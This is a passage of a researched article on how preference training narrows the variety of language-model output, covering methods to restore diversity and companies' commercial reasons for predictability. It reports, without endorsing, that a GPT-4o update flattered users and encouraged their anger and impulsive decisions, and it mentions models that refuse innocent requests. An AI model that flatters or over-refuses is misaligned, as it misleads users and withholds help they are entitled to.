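The paper's abstract describes this result as 45.6% more diverse, but 45.6 is the difference in percentage points between 8.5% and 54.1%. The diverse version produced more than six times as many distinct values as ordinary DPO. The task suits the method because any correctly formatted description of a person earned the same reward, whether the name was rare or common.

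The abstract's other main figure, a 74.6% increase in story diversity over ordinary DPO, comes from lists of five keywords for a story, generated at ρ = 30%. The reward for these lists was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from ordinary DPO contained 31 distinct words, and "witness" appeared 11 times. The lists from the diverse version contained 58 distinct words and had the same average reward.

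The gain was much smaller in whole stories. The original Llama turned each list of keywords into a one-paragraph story. Stories based on the diverse lists had 15% more distinct words than those based on ordinary DPO's lists, and a 2% lower reward. At ρ = 50%, they had 30% more distinct words and a 7% lower reward. The newly trained model wrote only the keywords, so this doesn't show how varied its own stories would be.

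### Separating variety from closeness to the reference model

The KL penalty in RLHF combines two quantities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - H(\pi)$$

H(π) is the entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives answers that the reference model considers unlikely. Ordinary RLHF gives both the same weight, β. In Soft Preference Learning, Slocum and colleagues give entropy its own weight, α:

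$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

A developer can now ask for more variety without also holding the model closer to the reference. If a share p of raters prefers answer y to the alternative, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}$$

When 60% of raters prefer one of two answers, the reference model gives both equally often, and β = 0.1, a model trained with ordinary RLHF (α = 0.1) gives the majority's answer 98% of the time. That falls to 88% with α = 0.2 and to 60%, matching the raters' split, with α = 1.

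Slocum and colleagues don't recommend setting α = 1, because quality fell at high values. A possible reason is that, at α = 1 and β = 0.1, the formula raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 0.1, so a text that was a million times less likely than another becomes only about four times less likely. This removes much of the reference model's information about fluent English, and the reward has to make up for the loss.

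Soft Preference Learning has the same effect as applying a temperature of α/β to whole answers from an ordinary DPO model. Slocum and colleagues compared it with normal temperature, which applies to one token at a time, by training Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF. In two sample stories about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model called the doctor Amelia both times. At a temperature of 1.4, one of the two stories became fragments of code and stray names. Soft Preference Learning with α/β = 2 produced two readable stories, one about Alanna and one about Emma, although Emma's story contained a confusing reference to an estranged brother.

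Across all nine pairings of three quality measures with three variety measures, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than temperature alone. In six of them, it also beat temperature combined with rules that discard unlikely tokens. Quality still declined as α rose, but the output never became mostly nonsense.

Variety can also improve accuracy when a model gets several attempts. Karouzos and colleagues compared two versions of Olmo 3 that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on one try. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy by 15 percentage points for the version with more varied correct solutions and by 7 for the other.

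Slocum and colleagues found a similar benefit on hard problems. With 128 attempts at the hardest school mathematics questions, a Mistral model trained with their method beat ordinary DPO by 10% and DPO at a higher temperature by 4%. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where it makes sense to concentrate on the most likely method. The hard questions were part of a sample of 200, so the 4% lead may amount to a few problems.

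### Raising the reward of unlikely answers

When two answers earn the same reward, RLHF's ideal solution keeps whatever imbalance the reference model had between them. GX-Chen and colleagues cancel the imbalance with a method called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the good answers, the method finds the one that the reference model considers most likely, called the anchor z, and gives every good answer y the reward

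$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Answers below the threshold keep their original reward. The bonus is largest for the good answers that the reference model would rarely give. Here is an example with three answers and β = 0.1:

| Answer | Reference model | Reward | Ordinary optimum | MARA reward | MARA optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 60% | 1 | 94% | 1 | 50% |
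| B, correct | 4% | 1 | 6% | 1.27 | 50% |
| C, wrong | 36% | 0 | under 0.01% | 0 | under 0.01% |

A starts out 15 times as likely as B, so B's bonus is 0.1 × ln 15, or 0.27. Dividing this by β and exponentiating gives 15, which cancels A's initial advantage. The threshold matters because every answer at or above it ends up equally likely. If the developer sets it at 0.8, an answer that scores 0.8 becomes as common as one that scores 1.

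In the experiment where Qwen2.5-3B had to reply with 1 or 2, many runs with MARA gave the two numbers about equally often, while nearly all the ordinary runs settled on one. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on real requests to a chatbot, using a learned reward model. The table compares MARA with RLOO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The quality scores come from a reward model that was not used in training.

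| Model | Quality | Distinct word sequences | Difference in meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed KL penalty | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

On their project page, GX-Chen and colleagues describe MARA as improving diversity "with no loss in quality". The quality scores support the claim about quality, but the evidence for greater diversity is mixed. MARA's answers used more varied words but differed no more in meaning than RLOO's. The number of distinct kinds of answer rose clearly only with the reversed penalty, and even there the uncertainty is large.

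The formula may explain this, because MARA makes good *texts* equally likely, not good ideas, so fifty wordings of one joke count as fifty answers. Long answers also tend to get a larger bonus, because the probability of a whole text falls with its length. The result was similar in one setting of a test on designing drug molecules, where MARA found more high-scoring molecules than the usual algorithm (6,834 against 6,569), but they covered fewer structurally distinct groups (59 against 67).

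Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each answer's reward by its current probability. An answer with a reward of 1 that appears 5% of the time then counts as 20, while one with a reward of 0.9 that appears 90% of the time counts as 1. Training settles when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward, so the KL penalty no longer has to prevent collapse. But an answer with half the reward of the best one remains half as likely, so a large number of mediocre answers could together appear more often than a few excellent ones.

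*Forty Shades of Blue* trains a single model to respond differently to each of a set of numbered tokens, rewarding it for both quality and variety. Software could then pick one of these tokens at random for each request.

Karouzos and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, because Olmo 3's Think model regained a little variety when trained that way. But the Instruct model lost variety under the same kind of training, so the evidence for the idea is weak.

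### Choosing the mix of views

On contested questions, a developer may care which views appear and how often, as well as how much the answers differ. With stance-distribution matching, a method from Dierking and colleagues, the developer sets a target share of answers for each point on a seven-point scale between two opposing values, such as deference to hierarchy and equal standing.

During training, one AI judge decides which prompts are relevant to the scale, and another places each answer on it. An answer with stance s then gets an addition to its reward of

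$$\log\frac{q(s)}{\hat p(s)}$$

Here q(s) is the target share for a stance and p̂(s) is its share among recent answers. If the target is 25% and only 10% of recent answers took that stance, the bonus is 0.92 points. If 50% took it, the model loses 0.69 points. In the ideal solution, this changes only how often each stance appears, not how RLHF ranks the answers within a stance, though Dierking and colleagues say that real training may not achieve this.

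They tested the method in two preliminary runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each run rewarded one side of one cultural value and set a target mix for another. The KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 for attitudes to hierarchy, and from 1.12 to 0.67 for individualism. The value without a target became one-sided as usual, with the rewarded side's share rising from 43% to 97% in one run. The results cover stances, not writing quality, and the same judge both guided the training and measured its success.

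The target also applies to all relevant questions together, so a model could meet it by always favouring hierarchy on half of them and equality on the other half. People who ask about many topics would then see both sides, but someone who repeats a question might get the same view every time.

### Why raising the temperature often fails

Users of a finished model can't retrain it, but they can often raise its temperature. This adds little useful variety when one answer has nearly all the probability, because a small increase leaves that answer far ahead and a larger one introduces senseless tokens.

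Suppose one token has 99.98% of the probability, a sensible alternative has 0.01%, and 100,000 senseless tokens share the remaining 0.01% equally.

| Next token | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The favourite | 99.98% | 24% |
| The sensible alternative | 0.01% | 0.24% |
| Any senseless token | 0.01% | 76% |

Doubling the temperature makes the sensible alternative 24 times as likely, but it makes nonsense more than 7,000 times as likely. Software can prevent the nonsense by first discarding the least likely tokens. A common rule keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up, say, 95% of the probability. In this example, the rule would also discard the sensible alternative, so the text would be fluent but no more varied.

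If a higher temperature gives each token a 1% chance of being senseless, only about 37% of 100-token answers will contain no senseless tokens. When Lanchantin and colleagues varied Llama's temperature on a task that involved inventing people, quality dropped sharply. Temperature works better when several sensible tokens already have a reasonable share of the probability.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

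Zhang and colleagues get more variety by changing the prompt, a method they call verbalized sampling. Their prompt tells the model to write five responses, each with a numerical probability, and to sample them at random from either the full distribution or only responses with a probability below 0.10. The user can read all five, or software can pick one.

Their explanation is that different requests have different most likely replies. For a coffee joke, the most likely reply is one stereotyped joke, but for five jokes with probabilities it is a varied set, because repeating one joke would be a strange answer. A collapsed model can therefore give its most likely reply to the second request and still produce variety. This fits Jang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o could describe a distribution accurately but couldn't sample from it one answer at a time.

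Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by asking Claude 4 Sonnet to list US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten trials, the stated probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. They differ from the model's actual probabilities of giving each state when asked directly for one, which would put California far ahead.

The creative writing data consists of 30 answers to each of 100 prompts per task, collected from a range of commercial and open models. The scores below are average embedding distances, as percentages.

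| Task | One answer per request | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Compared with direct requests, verbalized sampling increased variety by a factor of 1.9 for poems, 1.6 for stories and 2.1 for jokes. But asking for a list of five, without mentioning probabilities, achieved 59% to 89% of that improvement.

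Human raters saw a larger benefit from the probabilities in two of the three tasks, stories and poems. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of stories scored 2.74 with direct requests, 2.76 with lists and 3.06 with verbalized sampling. For poems, the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. For jokes, the list alone raised the score from 1.83 to 2.93, and the probabilities added only 0.08.

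The basic prompt somewhat lowered quality, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the drop was larger for the smaller models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, than for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two more elaborate versions, one with step-by-step thinking and one spread over several turns, improved the larger models' quality. The larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as the smaller ones. Users can get more variety by asking for less probable responses, and can also raise the temperature.

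Verbalized sampling also helped models simulate people. Zhang and colleagues had models play someone being urged to donate to charity. With the verbalized sampling prompt, GPT-4.1 reproduced the spread of real donations about as well as a small Llama model trained on the human conversations. GPT-4.1's replies were still harder to read than people's.

### Can a prompt undo the loss?

In Zhang and colleagues' most striking result, verbalized sampling retained about 66.8% of a base model's diversity. The figure comes from a single experiment in which 70-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3 continued poems. The base model scored 45.4% for diversity. When prompted directly, the model scored 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so the DPO version kept only 23.8% of the base model's diversity. With verbalized sampling, the score stayed around 30% at every training stage.

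Karouzos and colleagues conclude almost the opposite, writing that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". Their evidence is that turning off reasoning in 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models restored little or no variety on most of their tasks. This doesn't rule out that better prompts could help, because they didn't try asking for several answers at once or for probabilities.

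The two results are compatible if training narrows the range of replies to an ordinary request without erasing the alternatives, so that a different request can still produce them. Verbalized sampling leaves the default as narrow as before, though, so it doesn't help the many people who just ask for a story. It also didn't bring Tülu back to the base model's level of variety, although some of the base model's extra variety may have been bad poetry. Running both methods on the same Olmo 3 models and tasks would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of prompt.

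### Recovering a person's voice

A user who wants a model to write like a particular person can give it instructions, show it samples of that person's writing, or train it on their work. None of the methods above is designed for this.

Instructions have helped only partly. In van Nuenen's experiment, asking models to preserve the author's voice reduced their stylistic changes but didn't prevent them. In Mozo Quesada and colleagues' study, telling models to avoid clichés did little to change the names they gave characters. Banning a specific habit may replace it with another. If a model calls its heroine Elara 90% of the time, Lyra 8% and something else 2%, banning Elara would raise Lyra's share to 80%.

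A writing sample gives the model more information than a description does. But Reinhart et al. and Anand et al. gave all the assistants they tested human-written text to continue, and software could still tell most of the continuations from human writing.

These studies didn't compare requests with and without a sample, so samples may still help. Several texts by one author might also work better than a single passage. Most advice on prompting away an assistant's mannerisms lacks the same kind of comparison. A proper test would run the same request with and without the recommended instruction and compare both results with the user's own writing.

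Fine-tuning on an author's work directly changes the model's probabilities. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, supervised fine-tuning on human survey answers restored variety, but those answers came from many people. A model fine-tuned on only a few dozen of one person's emails and essays could repeat that person's favourite topics and phrases.

Fine-tuning also needs a prompt for each text, and few authors have written any. If an assistant writes the prompts, as Qwen models wrote the plans for Zierstek and colleagues' novels, its prose gets back into the training data. That project taught a model to write fiction in general, not to imitate a particular novelist.

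Researchers can use Baumler and colleagues' style measure to check whether a model has learned one author's voice. If it has, the measure should match the model's new texts to that author about as often as it matches the author's unaided texts to one another.

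## Why companies often prefer predictable output

Developers know several ways to make a model's answers more varied, but they have commercial reasons not to use them by default. Some customers build software that fails when the output changes, and others need everyone to get the same answer to the same question. Companies' own documentation supports some of these reasons, but there are only arguments for the others.

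### Software built on a model

Many businesses use a model through an API, an interface that lets their own programs send prompts and receive answers. Suppose an online shop's program uses a model to sort emails into "refund", "delivery" and "other". A program written to accept only those three words may be unable to process the reply "This looks like a refund request", even though a person would understand it. In October 2026 OpenAI released a test version of its Decisions API, which turns text and images into answers in a set data format. OpenAI evidently expects enough demand for machine-readable output to justify a separate product.

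Customers also want a model to behave the same way next month. In its API documentation, OpenAI warns that a prompt can work differently between versions of a model. It recommends automated tests and "pinned model versions", which are dated copies that stay the same. According to its *Changelog* (2026), OpenAI regularly updates the version that ChatGPT uses and recommends the GPT-6.2 family instead for software in production.

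Unexpected changes to a model can waste a lot of work. DigitalOcean, a cloud-computing company, writes that teams often spend weeks tuning prompts to one model's quirks, and that part of this work becomes a burden when the provider replaces the model. In *Dated model GPT-4o-2024-05-13 vs updated model GPT-4o*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer worried that updates would disrupt very specific prompts. Another, in *Model Versioning and Stability in Enterprise Applications*, asked how to keep a version stable without access to the model's weights. A few posts and a vendor's tutorial show that some customers have this concern, but not how many.

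A model can be stable and still produce varied output. If a pinned model produces eight jokes equally often today and does the same next month, its behaviour hasn't changed. A collapsed model could produce one joke every time before an update and a different one every time afterwards. So this is good evidence that customers want fixed formats and few surprises, but weak evidence that they want all answers to be alike.

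### Cheaper testing

Repetition makes faults easier to find. If a fault appears in a share p of the answers to a prompt, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Predictable output takes fewer runs to test. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing a fault, a tester needs 29 runs of the same prompt if the fault occurs in 10% of answers and 299 if it occurs in 1%. If the model always answers in the same way, one run is enough. This argument is based on arithmetic, not on data about what companies spend on testing.

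One developer in the forum thread *Prompt Regression Testing* pins a dated model and reruns a set of five to eight typical inputs. If a fault appeared in 1% of responses to each of eight inputs, a 95% chance of catching it on each input would take about 2,400 runs instead of eight. But the developer checks the answers against criteria rather than for an exact match, so the wording can vary as long as the content is right. Repetition also doesn't help with prompts outside the set, where a collapsed model could be wrong every time.

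### Questions with one right answer

A customer-support bot must not improvise company policy. Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days, and its bot gets this right in 99% of 10,000 conversations. The other 100 customers hear the wrong policy, and some will act on it. The case for predictability here also rests on argument alone, but it needs little evidence because only one answer is correct, even if the bot varies its wording. If the bot has learned that the limit is 60 days, predictability makes things worse, because the bot will misinform all 10,000 customers.

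Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, extended this reasoning to uncertain questions in a reply to Janus's post about text-davinci-002. He argued that a model 80% sure of a claim should say "probably" every time, rather than "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time.

Someone who collected thousands of answers could recover the 80% from the mixture of "yes" and "no", but most users see only one answer, which would not show any doubt. Christiano added that people who use base models usually lower the temperature to get reasonable answers, which causes other problems.

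Christiano also accepted that there are reasons to want varied output, and suggested that OpenAI offer both kinds of model. The argument for predictable output works for questions of fact because a model can express uncertainty with a word like "probably". It can't do that when asked for a joke, so it has to choose one and leave out the others.

Another commenter in the same discussion suggested that OpenAI's testing may have favoured models with less varied output. For WebGPT, an early model that answered questions using web searches, OpenAI had people compare versions that differed from the original model by varying amounts. According to the commenter, the raters judged how factual each answer was, so they had no reason to value variety. The commenter thought that raters shown three story ideas from each version would probably have chosen a version closer to the original.

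### A safety argument for narrow output

Hubinger and colleagues suggest in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that mode collapse might be desirable for safety. They consider using language models to predict what trustworthy people would write, for example in AI safety research. A model that often writes things no person would write is poorly suited to this.

The argument depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Let H be the distribution of human text and M the model's distribution. Training on next-token prediction reduces D_KL(H‖M), which is high when the model gives too little probability to something people write. RLHF is closer to reducing D_KL(M‖H), which is high when the model writes things that people wouldn't.

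Suppose people write A half the time and B half the time, and never write C.

| Model | A | B | C | D_KL(H‖M) | D_KL(M‖H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.11 | infinite |
| Narrow | 100% | 0% | 0% | infinite | 0.69 |

Next-token prediction favours the broad model, even though a tenth of that model's output is C, which no person would write. The other divergence favours the narrow model, which never writes C, although it also leaves out B.

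Hubinger and colleagues offer this as a possibility but don't test it. The comparison with RLHF relies on treating human approval as a measure of how likely a person is to write the text, but raters also approve of answers for being long or neatly formatted. The benefit also depends on which answer the model settles on. Hubinger and colleagues mention that a model trained to avoid harm can end up refusing innocent requests. They also see mode collapse as a possible sign that RLHF changes models in other, more worrying ways.

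### One default for a mass audience

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference". At that scale, a mannerism that offends 2% of users would offend 10 million people. A company that mainly wants to avoid complaints therefore has a reason to choose a bland style that few people mind, even if few love it. This is also an inference, since OpenAI doesn't say that it chose ChatGPT's style this way.

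The best default for the average user can still be wrong for most individuals, as it was in Fradkin and colleagues' simulation. A company that offers only one default may lose little, because users who would have preferred another style may never see it.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more flattering. The updated model also encouraged users' anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

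The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI had only the testers' impressions as a reason to hold back the update, and released it because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. It later described this as "the wrong call".

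By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The company now says it will block a release over problems with personality or reliability, even if the A/B results look good. It also plans to give more weight to testers' judgement.

Flattery is a different problem from mode collapse, but user ratings could easily miss both, because each rating concerns a single answer. A short A/B test has a similar weakness, because people can like a style for a week but be tired of it after a year. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

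The episode also gives companies a reason to be cautious about changing an assistant's manner. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance, but had to withdraw it within days.

### Why good writing is a low priority

Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the Olmo models, argues in *Why AI writing is mid*, from his newsletter Interconnects, that good writing conflicts with the way companies train assistants. Preference training has to balance helpfulness, clarity, honesty and other aims, and style is harder to measure than most of them. Developers also optimise for an average user and give their models only a few intended personalities, which Lambert attributes largely to "the benefits of predictability". People disagree about what good writing is, so averaging their preferences removes the quirks that make a voice distinctive.

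Lambert thinks neutrality is another obstacle. Companies train models not to express strong opinions, but he thinks the best writing takes a clear position. Training also optimizes for easier signals, such as flattery and length, that have little to do with good prose.

Good writing can take longer to read, and most ChatGPT users want information quickly. Lambert adds that companies often pay people per item to create training data, which gives those people a reason to avoid complex answers. But pay is probably only part of the explanation, because Arena's unpaid voters also tend to prefer the long, formatted answers typical of assistants.

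Lambert argues that no company will give up ability in mathematics or coding for slightly better prose, because writing isn't a lucrative market. His example is GPT-4.5, which wrote slightly better than other models, but OpenAI withdrew it soon after launch because it was slow and uneconomic. This is weak evidence of low demand, since a company may withdraw a model that costs too much to run even if many people like its prose.

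Lambert's account draws on his experience training models, but he doesn't test any of these causes separately. Many of the people preparing the next Olmo release thought that models with lower scores on tests such as AlpacaEval and Arena suited their needs better, which suggests a real conflict between style and scores. A company that competes on those rankings would have a reason to release the higher-scoring models.

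Lambert also doubts that better prose would improve most products. As models do more work as agents, nobody will read most of the text they produce. He says literary writing would make AI worse for most of his own uses.

### OpenAI retires most of its style guidance

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it described a section on formatting and another on the default conversational style, which was "warm, empathetic, and helpful". It announced a revision on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision drops most of the detailed style guidance and says style should adapt to what people prefer. The model should still approach questions objectively unless a user or developer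 explicitly asks for a particular perspective.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions. "Love humanity" and "be curious" no longer have their own sections, though some of their content remains. Mowshowitz objects to calling this a change in style guidance, because he doesn't see loving humanity as a matter of style. He considers the two versions similar in philosophy and practice.

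The revision moves OpenAI's stated aim away from a single style for all users, but it isn't evidence that ChatGPT's answers have become more varied. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Users who state no preference will still get a default style. With fewer written rules, that default may depend more on the training examples and on what raters like.

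### Who pays for long answers

The financial incentive to produce longer answers depends on how customers pay. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI's standard price for that model is $40 per million output tokens. At that price, a business that generates a million answers a month pays $20,000 if they average 500 tokens and $30,000 if they average 750. OpenAI earns more from the longer answers as long as the extra tokens cost it less than $10,000 to produce.

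Under a flat subscription, the company pays for the extra text. Suppose a subscriber asks 1,000 questions a month and each million tokens costs the company $10 to produce. An extra 250 tokens per answer then costs the company $2.50 a month, with no added revenue. Usage limits offset some of this cost, but subscribers may reach their limit sooner.

Charging by usage gives companies an incentive to produce longer output, but the prices don't show that any company acts on it. Competition also gives them a reason to shorten it, because business customers can compare the cost of a finished task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results "with fewer output tokens" and presents this as a benefit to users with usage limits and to businesses that pay for what they use. The tokens saved may include hidden reasoning, so people don't necessarily have less to read.

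The visible answers may be getting shorter too. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reports that Astra writes more concisely by default, consistent with the decline Borisov and colleagues measured in OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI suggests that developers revisit prompts that tell the model to be concise. An instruction that improved an older model's answers could make Astra's too brief, and surprises like this lead customers to pin a version.

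Variety also costs money when it requires more text. At Astra's standard price, one story of 1,000 tokens costs 4 cents, and five cost 20 cents. A customer who pays by the token can decide whether having five to choose from is worth the extra money. A company that sells flat subscriptions pays for the extra stories itself, so it has a reason to generate only one unless the user asks for more.

### Demand for distinctive models

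Some customers do want a less standard assistant. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let users choose from several default personalities, which can give people more choice without making any one personality less predictable. The Nerdy personality behind ChatGPT's goblins was one such option. It produced only a small share of the responses, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even a small share can represent many people.

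Companies also compete for people who care about prose. Lambert mentions that people have praised the writing of Moonshot's Kimi K2 models, and thinks the company put careful work into their data or training. He also expected someone to build a model just for writing, which would need a completely new post-training process. Pageshift Entertainment's novel-writing model is one such attempt.

Every's *I Tried the AI Model Built to Fix AI Writing* (2026) reviewed another writing-focused model in August, from a new lab that blames training for the sameness of AI prose. The reviewer was tired of groups of three, "not X, but Y" and short closing sentences about why something matters, and suspected that the large companies had neglected writing because coding was more lucrative. But the reviewer found the new model's writing less predictable without necessarily being better. This is one person's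 verdict, though it fits West and Potts's experiment with poems, in which originality barely correlated with what people preferred.
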